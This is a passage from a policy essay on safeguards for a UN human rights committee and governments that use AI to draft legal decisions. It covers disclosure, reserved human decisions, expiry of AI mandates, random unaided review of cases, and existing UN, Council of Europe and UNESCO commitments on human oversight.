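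Disclosure would at least let others know that a model was involved. Alexis Crews, who also spoke on the Carnegie Council panel, wants multilateral organisations to require it whenever AI helps to draft political speech. Readers learn little from a bare statement that someone used AI, because it could refer to a spelling check or to the whole legal argument. A more useful disclosure would include the model, its version and the work left to it. If 40 of 60 government statements on a customary rule listed the same model, a court could ask whether all 40 governments had really formed the belief they stated. But nobody can reliably check whether governments disclose their use of AI honestly. Disclosure also gives opponents a reason to attack the text, which puts honest governments at a disadvantage.

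The committee could reserve some decisions for people, such as every finding that a government violated someone's rights, and let the model handle deadlines and translations. Since 2024, New York State has similarly barred its agencies from letting automated systems make decisions without human oversight. Reserving decisions would lengthen the committee's backlog, and the rule would determine who signs a decision more than who thinks about it. It would be more effective if a member had to write down a provisional view of each case before seeing the model's draft.

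The committee could also use several independent models. It should keep their answers separate, since pooling twelve models did not bring them closer to human panels in the experiment on UN appointments. A second model also makes the committee less dependent on one developer. If an update changes the first model's answers, comparing them with the second model's may reveal the change, and if a company withdraws its model, the work can continue with the other. The committee would need a second licence, and its members, who are already short of time, would have more to read.

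States could put an expiry date on any formal mandate for an AI. The United States was able to stop the Appellate Body because the judges' terms ended and new appointments needed its consent. A treaty that appoints an AI could lapse after four years unless the parties renewed it, which would give them a regular chance to review the AI's record.

If every party must agree to renew the AI's mandate, one government that keeps losing can end the system for all the others, as happened to 132 WTO members. If a majority can renew it, a government that no longer trusts the AI needs a separate right to leave, like the notice clause in the American declaration. The treaty should also name the people who will take over if the mandate lapses. Otherwise the parties may renew a system they distrust because they have nothing to replace it with. An expiry date would do little to change habits of relying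 on the AI, although a ministry could at least put one on its software licence.

The most valuable safeguard is probably to have people decide some cases without AI. The committee could pick 50 of the 1,000 complaints at random and have members and junior staff decide them from the files before opening the model's drafts. This would catch widespread faults but often miss rare ones. If the model gets a tenth of all cases wrong, the sample will contain five errors on average and almost certainly at least one. If it gets one case in a hundred wrong, the chance of finding an error is only about 40%.

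The exercise would also keep people able to do the work, which most of the other safeguards depend on. Deciding 50 cases a year at three working days each would take 150 working days. When people and the model disagree, the people may be wrong, so someone else should compare the two decisions without knowing which one the model made. The biggest threat to the exercise is that a manager with a backlog will be tempted to cancel it after a year in which it found nothing.

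Finally, the committee could publish how often its reviewers overrule the model. A low figure could mean good drafts or careless reviewers, so the committee should publish it with the results of the cases members decide unaided. If members reach a different result from the model in 12% of those cases but overrule only 1% of the drafts they review, they are probably accepting many decisions they would not have made themselves. Some of the gap could be justified, because a draft may have persuaded them or the law may allow either result. Governments that lost their cases would quote the figures. Reviewers who know they are being counted may also make trivial edits, so the committee should count only changes to the outcome.

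### What the UN and governments have promised

Much of the UN's recent work on AI concerns systems that others build and sell. At the July 2026 summit, the UN launched a commission of more than 40 heads of state, UN leaders and company executives, but it can't make rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, thinks binding global rules are essentially impossible to achieve in the current political climate.

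The ITU has adopted a technical standard for testing AI models. Such tests could affect legal work if ministries used them to decide which models to buy. But someone would have to write the correct answers for a test on international law, and on the dispute over control they would have to choose one legal test or accept both.

A few commitments do cover governments' own decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this was a political statement and not a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers public authorities' use of AI where it could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and a government might well claim that exemption for legal advice on arming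 a militia.

In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, addressed mainly to states. They recommended that AI not replace ultimate human responsibility and that people not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

In 2022, the heads of UN organisations also endorsed principles for using AI within those organisations. These come closest to covering the work of a secretariat. They require humans to oversee AI systems, to be able to override them, and to make the decisions that affect people's fundamental rights. They don't set how long a reviewer must spend on a draft or require a public record of how often reviewers disagree.

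It is also unclear whether these principles bind the members of a human rights committee, who are independent experts and not UN employees. The principles would apply to the UN staff who prepare the committee members' drafts, and these staff are the people most likely to use the model.
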